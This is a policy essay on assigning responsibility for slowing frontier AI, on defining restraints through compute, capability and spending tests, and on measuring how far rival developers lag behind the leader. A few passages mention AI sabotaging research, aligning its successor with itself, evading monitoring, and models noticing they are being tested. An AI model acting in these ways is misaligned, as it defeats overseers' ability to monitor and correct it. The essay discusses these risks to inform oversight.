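| Moral fault | If they ignored a known danger | If they knew a buyer was reckless | If they ignored warnings while able to act | Rare, apart from deliberate misuse |
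| Benefit | Revenue and influence | Sales | Tax revenue and military uses | Cheaper or better services |
| Capacity | Can stop their own training but not a rival's | Can refuse to sell | Can forbid training within their borders | Very little alone |
| Ties to those harmed | Customers and staff | Mostly other companies | Their own citizens | Family and neighbours |

If the duty falls on those who cause the risk, it falls first on developers. If it falls on those with the capacity to act, it falls on governments and perhaps chip suppliers. Assigning it to everyone who benefits would again include nearly everyone. Fault can't be assigned to a whole group, because it depends on what a particular company or official knew. Ties to particular people matter most for governments, but they also limit what governments owe to others. The US government has a special duty to protect Americans, but those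 ties alone would give it no special duty to protect Kenyans from an American company.

Even in one simple incident, different grounds for assigning a duty can point to different parties. If a company publishes an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and criminals use it to disable a hospital's computers, the company has helped to cause the harm but can't recall the copies. Dzah, writing about historical injustices, argues that capacity should have priority, so that a duty passes to capable states when the state that did the wrong cannot repair it. In the hospital case, the duty would pass to the police and to people who can secure the hospital's network. The company would benefit from this unless someone made it pay.

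The principle that whoever can act should act leaves out who would bear the burden. By this principle, the strongest swimmer on a beach seems to have the greatest responsibility to save a drowning child. *The Capacity to Aid* (2019) reports Miller's worry that the principle mixes how effective a rescuer would be with how great a burden the rescue would be. A chip supplier might be highly effective at slowing AI but lose most of its income by doing so. A government could impose the same limit with a smaller loss to itself, though it would have to answer to voters and investors.

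The other grounds can also be hard to measure. Iwaki (2024), in *Economic Misery, Ecological Unsustainability, and the Remedial Responsibility of the Global Affluent*, thinks it is nearly impossible to work out how much each participant in the world economy contributes to its harms or benefits from them. Iwaki suggests that people trying to solve a shared problem may agree to set these shares aside and ask who can do what. AI is easier in one respect, because far fewer organisations train frontier models than emit carbon. But it would still be difficult to divide the credit for a model's abilities among its developer, the makers of its chips, and the researchers whose published ideas it uses.

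Most calls for restraint also concern harm that hasn't happened yet, so nobody has caused it or benefited from it. In *Injustice and collectivization in world politics*, Elizabeth Kahn proposes that people who are likely to contribute to an unjust social structure in future now have a duty to act against that contribution. She links this to Collins's duties to organise. For AI, the duty would fall on companies planning larger training runs, including some that have not yet built anything dangerous.

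In the climate lectures, Miller assigned the duty to states first, leaving each to divide the cost among its own citizens. He thought individual emissions targets would fail because each person would be tempted to exceed them and no one could stop it. He did not think a world government was needed, because states would mostly comply with an agreement they found fair if they could see others complying. But he noticed that negotiators tend to choose whichever principle of fairness suits their own side. The grounds in the table create the same temptation, since each is a respectable principle. A developer will stress the capacity of governments, and a government that dislikes regulation will stress that companies build the models.

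### Shared responsibility and many hands

The political theorist Iris Marion Young studied harms that large numbers of people produce by ordinary, lawful behaviour, and thought that looking for the guilty party was often the wrong approach to them. Her main example was clothing made in sweatshops. A shopper who buys a cheap shirt has not wronged any particular worker, but she takes part in the process that keeps wages low. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Young argued that everyone who takes part shares a responsibility to change the process, which they can meet only by acting with others. This responsibility concerns future action and does not imply guilt. How much each person should do depends on her power, her privilege, her interest in change, and her access to groups that can already act together.

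Young's approach gives the users in the last column of the table something to do. Someone who pays for a chatbot has almost no influence on their own over its developer, but they may belong to a union, a professional association or a political party. Young also expected the people harmed to take part, since they have the strongest interest in change and often understand the problem best.

In a foreword to Young's book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected to Young's reluctance to blame people for past failures to act. If people have a responsibility today and ignore it, she argued, then they will later have done something wrong. On the five-blank form, Young fills in who acts but leaves out what follows if they don't. That may be reasonable for a shopper or a chatbot user, but it is much too lenient for a company that promised to stop a training run and carried on.

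Responsibility can also get lost inside an organised group. Dennis Thompson, another political theorist, named "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about public officials. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson rejected both blaming whoever is at the top and blaming everybody. He wanted to ask what each official contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion was a real excuse.

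Dzah takes an extreme case from the political theorist Anna Stilz. In November 1979 an Air New Zealand flight hit Mount Erebus, a volcano in Antarctica, killing all 257 people on board. An inquiry found that the main cause was poor organisation at the company, which had led to a faulty computer flight plan. Several employees had contributed, but none could reasonably have foreseen the crash. Dzah concludes that the airline should bear the responsibility, because the employees' individual shares of it don't add up to the whole.

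Something similar could happen at an AI company. One team might assume that a second had tested a model for dangerous abilities, while the second assumed that managers would delay the release if anyone raised a doubt. Under Collins's account, the company can have a duty because it can make decisions, but its employees still wouldn't know what each of them has to do. That is why the example in the first section, which gave the duty to a company's directors, was better than "each frontier developer must".

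### What bystanders do

Philosophers can show that a duty on everyone is unclear, but experiments are needed to test whether people do less when others could act. The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané ran the most famous experiment in New York in 1968. Four years earlier, newspapers had reported, with much exaggeration, that 38 witnesses ignored the murder of Kitty Genovese.

Each student sat alone in a small room and talked over an intercom about the difficulties of college life. The other voices were recordings. One was of a young man who mentioned that he was prone to seizures and later seemed to have one, stammering and asking for help. Some students believed they were the only person listening, while others believed that one or four other students could also hear him. The students couldn't hear how anyone else reacted, so any difference in their responses had to come from how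 many people they believed were listening.

| What the student believed | Sought help before the seizure ended | Sought help within six minutes |
|---|---|---|
| No other listeners | 85% | 100% |
| One other listener | 62% | 85% |
| Four other listeners | 31% | 62% |

Darley and Latané called the effect diffusion of responsibility. The students who stayed in their rooms were not indifferent, and many were trembling or sweating when the experimenter came in. They could suppose that somebody else had already acted, and they seemed unable to decide whether to do so themselves.

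In a later, more encouraging study, Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020) examined security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and the English city of Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten conflicts, by gesturing, pulling people apart or comforting the victim. Somebody was more likely to intervene when more people were present.

The two findings are compatible because one concerns how likely each person is to help, and the other how likely the victim is to get help. Suppose five listeners had heard the seizure and each had an independent 31% chance of seeking help before it ended. The chance that at least one of them would do so is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%, almost exactly the same as with a single listener.

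A victim needs only one helper, but a halt that covers every developer fails if one of them continues, so a group reliable enough for a rescue may not be reliable enough for a halt. If five developers each had an 85% chance of holding back, and they decided independently, all five would hold back only 44% of the time. Real developers watch each other closely, so their decisions wouldn't be independent, but having more developers would still make a full halt harder.

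Neither study can show how states and firms behave. The students and passers-by had seconds or minutes to react, and they weren't earning money from the emergency. A government has months, lawyers and staff whose job is to notice what others are doing. In September, Washington and the AI companies each said that the other should act first. This could have been diffusion of responsibility, but it could equally be that both had good commercial or political reasons not to act, and would have behaved the same way even if no one else could act.

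### Coordination without an agreement

Grace argues that people overestimate how much organisation they need. Her example is that almost nobody eats sand, even without a treaty or an inspector, because eating sand is bad for the person who does it and everyone knows this. If advanced AI is so dangerous that building it is a bad choice for the builder too, then spreading good information might be nearly enough.

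Grace also describes coordination through social pressure. Few people wear Victorian dress, even if they think it looks better than modern clothing, because it would now be strange. Norms about acceptable speech can spread even when only a small core of people believe in them, because others fear criticism for not joining in. Governments may also adopt similar rules separately because they have similar interests. She thinks widespread disapproval of dangerous AI research could deter many more people from taking part than those who are personally worried about it.

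The comparison with sand is weak for AI as things stand. Grace cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5–10%. Someone with that estimate can still want to build it, for money or scientific glory, or in the belief that a rival would be more careless. Eating sand offers no such rewards. Grace acknowledges that the harms of AI may come late and that the people deciding may place great value on a chance of success. She also concedes that, even with good information, there would still be "irrational people and people with unusual values" to deal with. They matter more with AI because a single developer who goes ahead could endanger everybody, whereas someone who eats sand harms only himself.

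Norms can help restrain a frontier developer because it depends on many other people. A developer that defies the norm will have a much harder time if engineers won't join it, investors won't fund it and suppliers won't sell to it. Grace points out that countries have barely pursued the genetic manipulation of human beings, even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement against it. When a scientist in China edited the genes of babies anyway, China imprisoned him. That norm survived, but a state enforced it and the violation did limited damage. A single violation involving a dangerous AI might do too much damage for the norm to survive.

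Grace would probably find this too pessimistic. She suspects, though she admits this may be unfair, that people who think about AI risk dismiss any measure that would not stop every project. A norm that deterred most developers would leave fewer for governments to deal with, and even a temporary delay has some value. But the norm would have to be specific enough to follow. A biologist can usually tell whether an experiment involves editing a human embryo, whereas an engineer who wanted to obey "We must slow the building of AI that can do AI research" would not know which of next week's tasks to refuse.

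## Defining the restraint so that it shows whom it binds

An engineer can refuse a task under a restraint only if the restraint describes that task. The description also determines who has to obey, so two rules that could both be described as ways to slow AI may bind different groups. A rule against training any model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would bind a few large companies. A rule against keeping more than 16 advanced AI chips without an inspector would also bind universities and cloud providers that have never trained a large model.

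### Five acts and the people they bind

| Act | Who must obey | What they may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | Anyone planning a training run above the cap | Train smaller models and look for better methods |
| Limit on automated AI research | Companies that use AI to develop AI | Do the same research with people or older models |
| Ban on certain research | Individual researchers, their funders and publishers, chip designers | Use the methods they already have |
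| Condition on release | Anyone offering a model to outsiders | Use the model internally |
| Cap on unmonitored chips | Owners of chip clusters, whatever they use them for | Run permitted work under inspection |

The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, combines the first, third and fifth acts. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to hand over its training code, its data and an estimate of the compute, then wait for written approval from inspectors at the site. A developer could start a run below 10²² FLOP without telling anyone.

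A lower ceiling, 10²³, applies to further training of models that existed before the treaty. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were already above 10²⁴, and anyone could download many of them. The drafters saw no way to stop people from running these models but thought governments could prevent large modifications. This ceiling would therefore bind companies that only adapt other people's models. The treaty would also presume that anyone who broke the training limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove the developer's intent.

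The limit on chips is meant to make the limits on training enforceable. It allows clusters equivalent to 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, on the drafters' fairly optimistic assumptions, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate, someone with a hidden cluster of this size would need only 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, the threshold for monitoring, but two years to reach 10²⁴, the threshold for the ban. Governments would have 120 days to find every larger cluster and bring it under monitoring. The drafters' examples of larger clusters include "every supercomputer", so a national weather service might have to admit inspectors even if it had no interest in AGI.

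Capping compute is not enough if researchers keep finding ways to get more out of it. The draft therefore restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across unmonitored sites, and on making or designing better AI chips. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited part of this work. The drafters estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it. Some are professors and some work for chip companies, so this act binds people whom a cap on training would not reach. It is also the hardest of the three to obey from the text alone, because it covers methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance", and a researcher unsure whether an idea qualified would have to ask the treaty's technical body.

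A limit on automated AI research is closer to the sample sentence. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest letting companies use a model for AI research only after some time, perhaps nine months, has passed since it finished training. They think this would slow the feedback from each model to the next and delay the point at which an AI could sabotage the research or align its successor with itself. The rule binds the company using the model, even if another company trained it. A start-up that rents a new model to design its own would therefore also have to wait, unless the drafter exempted it.

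A condition on release binds the fewest people, and whom it binds depends heavily on what "release" means. In June 2026, Anthropic asked for governments to have the power to block risky models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). It later drafted a bill for US lawmakers. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model's "release or use" only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The words "or use" may extend the power to models that a developer keeps to itself. But the government probably couldn't block an AI that gradually speeds up AI research, because no particular disaster would be imminent.

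### Three laws that turn a number into a list

Legislators have used training compute to decide which companies a law covers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite reaching the threshold, and the Commission can decide that a model below the threshold does.

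California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first such law in the United States. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A "large frontier developer" is one whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new frontier model and report serious safety incidents. Only the large ones must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarize for the state the risks from using their models internally.

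New York copied these definitions. Its governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment replaced an earlier compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test. The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The amended text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), limits "person" to individuals and nongovernmental organisations, so a government agency that trained its own model would not be a frontier developer.

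| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue test | None | $500 million, for the heavier duties | $500 million, for the heavier duties |
| Models covered | Those above the threshold, plus any the Commission designates | Those above the threshold | Those above the threshold |
| Duties apply from | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

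These definitions are hard to turn into company names because developers rarely publish their training compute. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the EU threshold, so the Act reaches well beyond the five American developers named earlier. But DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was close to the frontier when it came out, falls below that threshold, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the estimate in MIRI's draft. Epoch AI has estimated that xAI's Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which puts it above the higher American threshold. The heavier American duties also depend on revenue, so a new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell could avoid them even if it trained the largest model in the world.

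None of these laws directly slows AI development, since a company can train as large a model as it likes if it does the required tests and paperwork. But someone drafting a restraint could borrow the laws' definitions and attach a stronger duty to them.

### When the frontier falls below the threshold

In December 2026 Anthropic published figures that make the American definitions look out of date. Most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, whose essay accompanied the figures, attributes them to rapid progress in algorithms. A restraint triggered only by a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore miss most of one leading developer's new models.

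Anthropic's total includes the later stages of training, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, citing a clarification by the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish. A model first learns to predict text, which is called pretraining. Developers then improve it by reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well.

California and New York count the later stages too. Suppose a company trains a model with 7 × 10²⁵ operations and adds 2 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning. The total of 9 × 10²⁵ is below the threshold. If the company adds another 2 × 10²⁵ six months later, the total rises to 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the updated model is a frontier model. But if it trains three separate models at 9 × 10²⁵ each, it uses 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations without becoming a frontier developer. The EU also counts compute used to generate artificial training data, which neither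 state's definition mentions.

The state laws identify a company by its largest model, but they don't apply the main duties to everything the company makes. If one Claude model exceeded 10²⁶, Anthropic is a frontier developer, and its revenue makes it a large one. California would require it to produce a risk plan and publish a report on that model. The law requires neither for a Claude model below the threshold, although Anthropic publishes safety reports on such models anyway. A legislature could change a few words so that a company with one frontier model had the same duties for all its general-purpose models. That change would not cover a developer that never crossed the threshold. Kaplan thinks a company could stay at the frontier in future without a training run above 10²⁶, even if it put no limit on the speed of its own research, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*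 (2026).

The damage may be smaller than it looks. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10²⁶. If the most dangerous abilities appear only in the largest models, a high threshold would still cover those models for a while. Nesov's suggestion is an outsider's guess, and Anthropic has not published a figure for each model.

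Lowering the threshold is the simplest remedy. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, as 机器之心 also reports. Kaplan's figures give only an upper limit, so they don't show how many Claude models this would cover. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), David Sacks, the White House adviser who told AI companies to stop asking permission, objects that Anthropic's bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and harm start-ups. A revenue test answers much of that objection, since few start-ups earn $500 million a year. But the threshold would still go out of date again, because the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling.

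By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can check the result. Training compute does well on the first two criteria. The alternatives track danger or effort more closely but tend to do worse on at least one of the three.

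### Testing what the model can do

A capability test would bind anyone whose model reached a set level of ability, however little compute was used to train it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed something close to this in November 2026. His measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Each developer would promise not to pass a common limit until it could monitor and understand its AI well enough.

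Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but thought that loss had serious drawbacks as a limit. The clearest is that it doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower, and so better, loss than its o3 (0.876 against 0.902), but o3 scored higher on Anthropic's index of general ability (149 against 137). A limit set between those two losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 was the more capable model.

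Loss is also easy to manipulate. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a developer could adjust its training to make the number look worse at almost no cost. To look weaker on a broad index of abilities, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results. Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which he considers riskier. In Anthropic's tests of four recent models, those with larger pretrained bases misbehaved less. He calls that evidence preliminary, partly because the best-behaved model was also the most likely to notice it was being tested.

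Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of finished models, including whether they can evade monitoring and how far they speed up AI research. These tests suit a condition on release, because the model already exists by then. They are less suitable for deciding who may start training, because a developer can't be sure what its next model will be able to do. Someone would also need access to unreleased models to run the tests, so a capability limit requires work from outside evaluators as well as developers.

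### Counting research, and naming companies

Another option is to measure a company's total research compute, which would bind a developer that trained many efficient models even if none was large. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers use so much of it on experiments, artificial data and reinforcement learning. An early version of New York's law had a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. But that threshold applied to the cost of training a model, so it would have let the same cheap models through.

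Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would limit the share of a company's computing used to make models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. Each company would log the chip-hours and type of work for each workload. They admit that ordinary logs would be too easy to falsify, but argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. Lifland and colleagues would instead set minimum shares, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety work, which leaves 5% for everything else. They would require companies to publish the code and results of their safety work, so that they had little reason to hide capabilities research in it.

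The weak point is deciding what counts as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026) note in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* that a legislator could avoid the problem by counting everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower definition, so that companies can move compute to safety research and to serving customers, but they would rather include some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. They also exclude anything that uses little compute, which keeps auditing manageable but could miss a researcher whose small experiment led to a much more efficient training method.

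Anthropic has published some of the information that such a rule would need. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates its compute. Anthropic expects outside evaluators to monitor these figures. Until they do, a regulator would have to rely on the developer's own account of how fast it is developing AI.

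The most direct way to show whom a restraint binds is to name them. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed the warships that each country was to scrap, which left little room for argument. Naming would work less well for AI companies than for battleships, which took years to build and were hard to hide, because a company can quickly start a new subsidiary that isn't on the list. The list would also miss new companies until someone added them. In the United States, a listed company might argue that the restraint was a punishment, and the Constitution forbids laws that punish named parties without a trial.

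A regulator can get much of the benefit by writing a definition first and then publishing the names of those it covers. According to PolicyRisk, from January 2027 large frontier developers will have to file a disclosure before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed. The European Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk. Anyone can then ask why a company is missing, though a developer can legally be absent if all its models stay below the threshold.

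### The sample sentence with a defined act

In "We must slow the building of AI that can do AI research", the delay proposed by Lifland and colleagues can replace "slow the building", and a spending test can replace "we":

"A company that spends more than $1 billion a year on computing for AI research must not use an AI model in that research until nine months after the model's training ended."

The $1 billion figure is invented, and a legislator would need evidence to choose a better one. But the sentence now binds identifiable companies, and an engineer at one of them could tell whether they may use a model by looking up when it finished training. The sentence places no duty on university laboratories or chipmakers unless they spend that much on AI research.

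"Ended" needs a definition too, because developers keep training their models after the first version is ready. Otherwise, a company could give a year-old model a large upgrade and claim the nine months had already passed. The drafter could borrow from the California and New York laws, which count fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" as part of a model's training, and restart the nine months after each. A small company could still use a model on the day of its release, so the drafter also needs to know how far behind the frontier such companies are.

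## Counting the developers that could go ahead anyway

If the leading developer stops, another can catch up and carry on. Follower lag is the time the next developer needs to reach the level at which the leader stopped. It gives a rough measure of what a restraint achieves when some developers ignore it:

1. List the developers by capability.
2. Estimate the follower lag of each.
3. Remove those who would stop.
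4. Take the shortest lag among those who remain. That is the time gained.

How long restraint delays the technology depends on the smallest lag among the developers that continue, not the average, because any one of them can take the technology past the point where the others stopped. Suppose the leader stops and two developers continue, one four months behind and the other ten. The delay is four months. Persuading the closer developer to stop as well would add six months, but persuading only the other would add nothing.

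### The list in December 2026

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent lag figures. It uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka looks back to the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 337, a level Anthropic had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323 and was 177 days behind.

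OpenAI, Google and xAI keep the weights of their best models private, so Raschka's lags don't cover them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 tests into a single scale of ability. The ten best models in late 2025, including some from all three companies, were within about 0.2 units of each other, and the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year. At that rate, the tenth model was a little over four months behind the first. That estimate is a year old, but closed models still led in September 2026. They took the top four places on another Artificial Analysis index, and open-weight models took the next four, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

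Other developers are less certain to belong on the list. Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu, made the open-weight model that scored highest on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October. Barry puts its lag at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *Open Language Models*, Lambert's (2026) lecture on the history of open-weight models, also covers Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, the French company Mistral and the chipmaker Nvidia. Lambert (2026) discusses a small new model from Thinking Machines, an American start-up, in *Podcast #21*.

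| Developer | Country | Latest evidence of its position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Highest public score, December 2026 |
| OpenAI, Google, xAI | United States | Within a few months of the lead, late 2025 |
| Meta | United States | Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in July 2024; no newer figure on the same scale |
| Amazon | United States | 177 days behind, December 2026 |
| Moonshot | China | 93 days behind, December 2026 |
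| Z.ai | China | 6–7 months behind on cybersecurity, October 2026 |
| DeepSeek | China | About 2 to 8 months behind, depending on the test, spring 2026 |
| Alibaba, MiniMax | China | Open-weight models, but no separate lag figure |
| Mistral | France | Open-weight models, but no separate lag figure |
| Nvidia, Thinking Machines | United States | Open-weight models, but no separate lag figure |

### Reading off the time gained

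The third step, removing those who would stop, needs the most judgement. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) treats both Anthropic and OpenAI as wanting to pace. Kaplan, replying to OpenAI's proposal of common limits, wrote that he was eager to work on shared measures. But a developer can want to pace and still be unwilling to stop while rivals continue. A developer that would stop only if the others did should stay on the list until they do.

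If Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI all stop and everyone else carries on, Moonshot is the nearest developer left, so the delay is about three months on Raschka's figures. If Amazon stops too, the delay is still about three months. If Moonshot stops too but Amazon doesn't, the delay is at most 177 days, and could be much shorter because Z.ai or DeepSeek might catch up before Amazon does.

| Who stops | Nearest developers left | Time gained |
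|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenAI, Google, xAI | A few months at most |
| All American developers | Moonshot | About three months on Raschka's figures, six on MIRI's |
| All American developers and Moonshot | Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba | Longer, but nobody has measured it on the same scale |
| All American and Chinese developers | Possibly Mistral | "A couple of years" on MIRI's estimate |

In 2025, MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that an American pause might give about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would last until the next closest developer caught up. The treaty added that nobody knows how far the frontier is from superintelligence, so six months might be most of the time remaining or a small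 part of it.

The estimate of a couple of years deserves the least confidence, because few measurements exist for developers outside the United States and China, and those developers can build on existing models. Anyone has been able to download Kimi K3.1 Pro since 4 November, and copies would remain even if its developer, Moonshot, stopped work. A company in Paris or Seoul could therefore start about three months behind the public frontier, though it would still need the computing power and skill to improve the model.

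### Why the estimates disagree

In July 2026 Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, ranked above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of front-end coding (programming the parts of a website that users see). Axios reported the result under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). British and American government testers then tried the same model on cyberattacks. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it "significantly below" the newest frontier models. Both results can be right because the tests measured different skills.

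The choice of test affects estimates of general ability too. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. The same model was only 2.2 months behind on an Artificial Analysis index, according to yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*.

Part of the difference may come from tests that developers can see in advance. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were 4–6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8–10 months behind on private ones. Developers can deliberately or accidentally train a model to answer questions that are already on the internet. Private tests are therefore a better guide to how soon a follower could replace the leader, although outsiders can't check them as easily.

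Followers are not always further behind on dangerous skills than on general ability, judging by CAISI's assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. When Z.ai released the model in June 2026, CAISI judged its overall ability similar to that of a model from December 2025 and its cyber ability similar to that of one from February 2026. That put it six months behind overall and four months behind on cyber.

Estimates of how far a model trails the frontier can differ even among cyber tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks that each tested a particular skill, and nearly seven months behind on simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. One of these networks requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI gives the second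 result less weight because it used only a few networks. The longer tests seem more relevant to restraint on automated research, because that research also requires working for hours without help, but a model that stalls may lack either the technical skill or the persistence.

Lag estimates also vary because companies release models at intervals. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that a follower rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier leader. An analyst can compare it with the leading model that scored just above it or just below it, which can give different answers, or draw a smooth curve through all the scores. The estimate also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind by 3 December, because 29 days had passed. Moonshot may have been working on a better model throughout.

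Another problem is that these studies all measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, whereas the time a restraint gains depends on how long the follower will take to catch up. Epoch AI reports that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months, or 8 points, behind the frontier on its index of general ability, and that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. A follower improving at that rate would need almost seven months to gain 8 points. The leaders apparently gained those points faster, so the four-month figure would understate the time a restraint gains if followers couldn't match the leaders' speed.

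A reasonable rough forecast is that the nearest Chinese developer is three to eight months behind the leading American one. That range includes MIRI's figure of six months and the average gap of seven months that Epoch AI found between Chinese and American models since 2023. The gap Epoch AI found varied from four to 14 months, so someone planning a restraint should not rely on having more than three.

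### Models that nobody outside has tested

All of these estimates use models that outsiders can test. Raschka warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If Anthropic has an unreleased model well ahead of Fable 5.2 and stops there, the 93-day estimate understates how far Moonshot has to go. Companies that are behind also have private models, which shortens the lag. Moonshot was already offering Kimi K3.1 Pro to customers in October, before it published the weights, so the company took less than 64 days to match Anthropic's public model.

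The leaders also have knowledge that doesn't show up in any model's score. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the material "could accelerate other AI developers". A company could use that reason to hide embarrassing facts, but METR was still free to share its main conclusions about risk. If Anthropic is right, followers lack information that would help them catch up faster if it leaked.

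Private models are the main concern for the sample sentence because developers can already use them in their own research. A regulator who wanted an accurate list of the developers that could go ahead would need to inspect the leading developers and their followers, including followers in countries that might refuse inspection.

### Whether followers would slow down too

The procedure treats lag as fixed, but a follower's speed depends partly on what the leader does. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) looks at how companies with a tenth of a leader's computing power stay close behind. They can invent better methods, copy the leader's methods, or train their own models on the output of the leader's, a practice loosely called distillation.

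Inventing better methods doesn't obviously favour smaller companies, because AI companies use most of their computing for experiments and the leaders can run more of them. Copying helps smaller companies more. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several companies built their own reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. Knowing that something works saves a follower from spending money on ideas that don't. But the follower still has to run the training, and if that takes three months, a leader that hasn't stopped gets three months further ahead.

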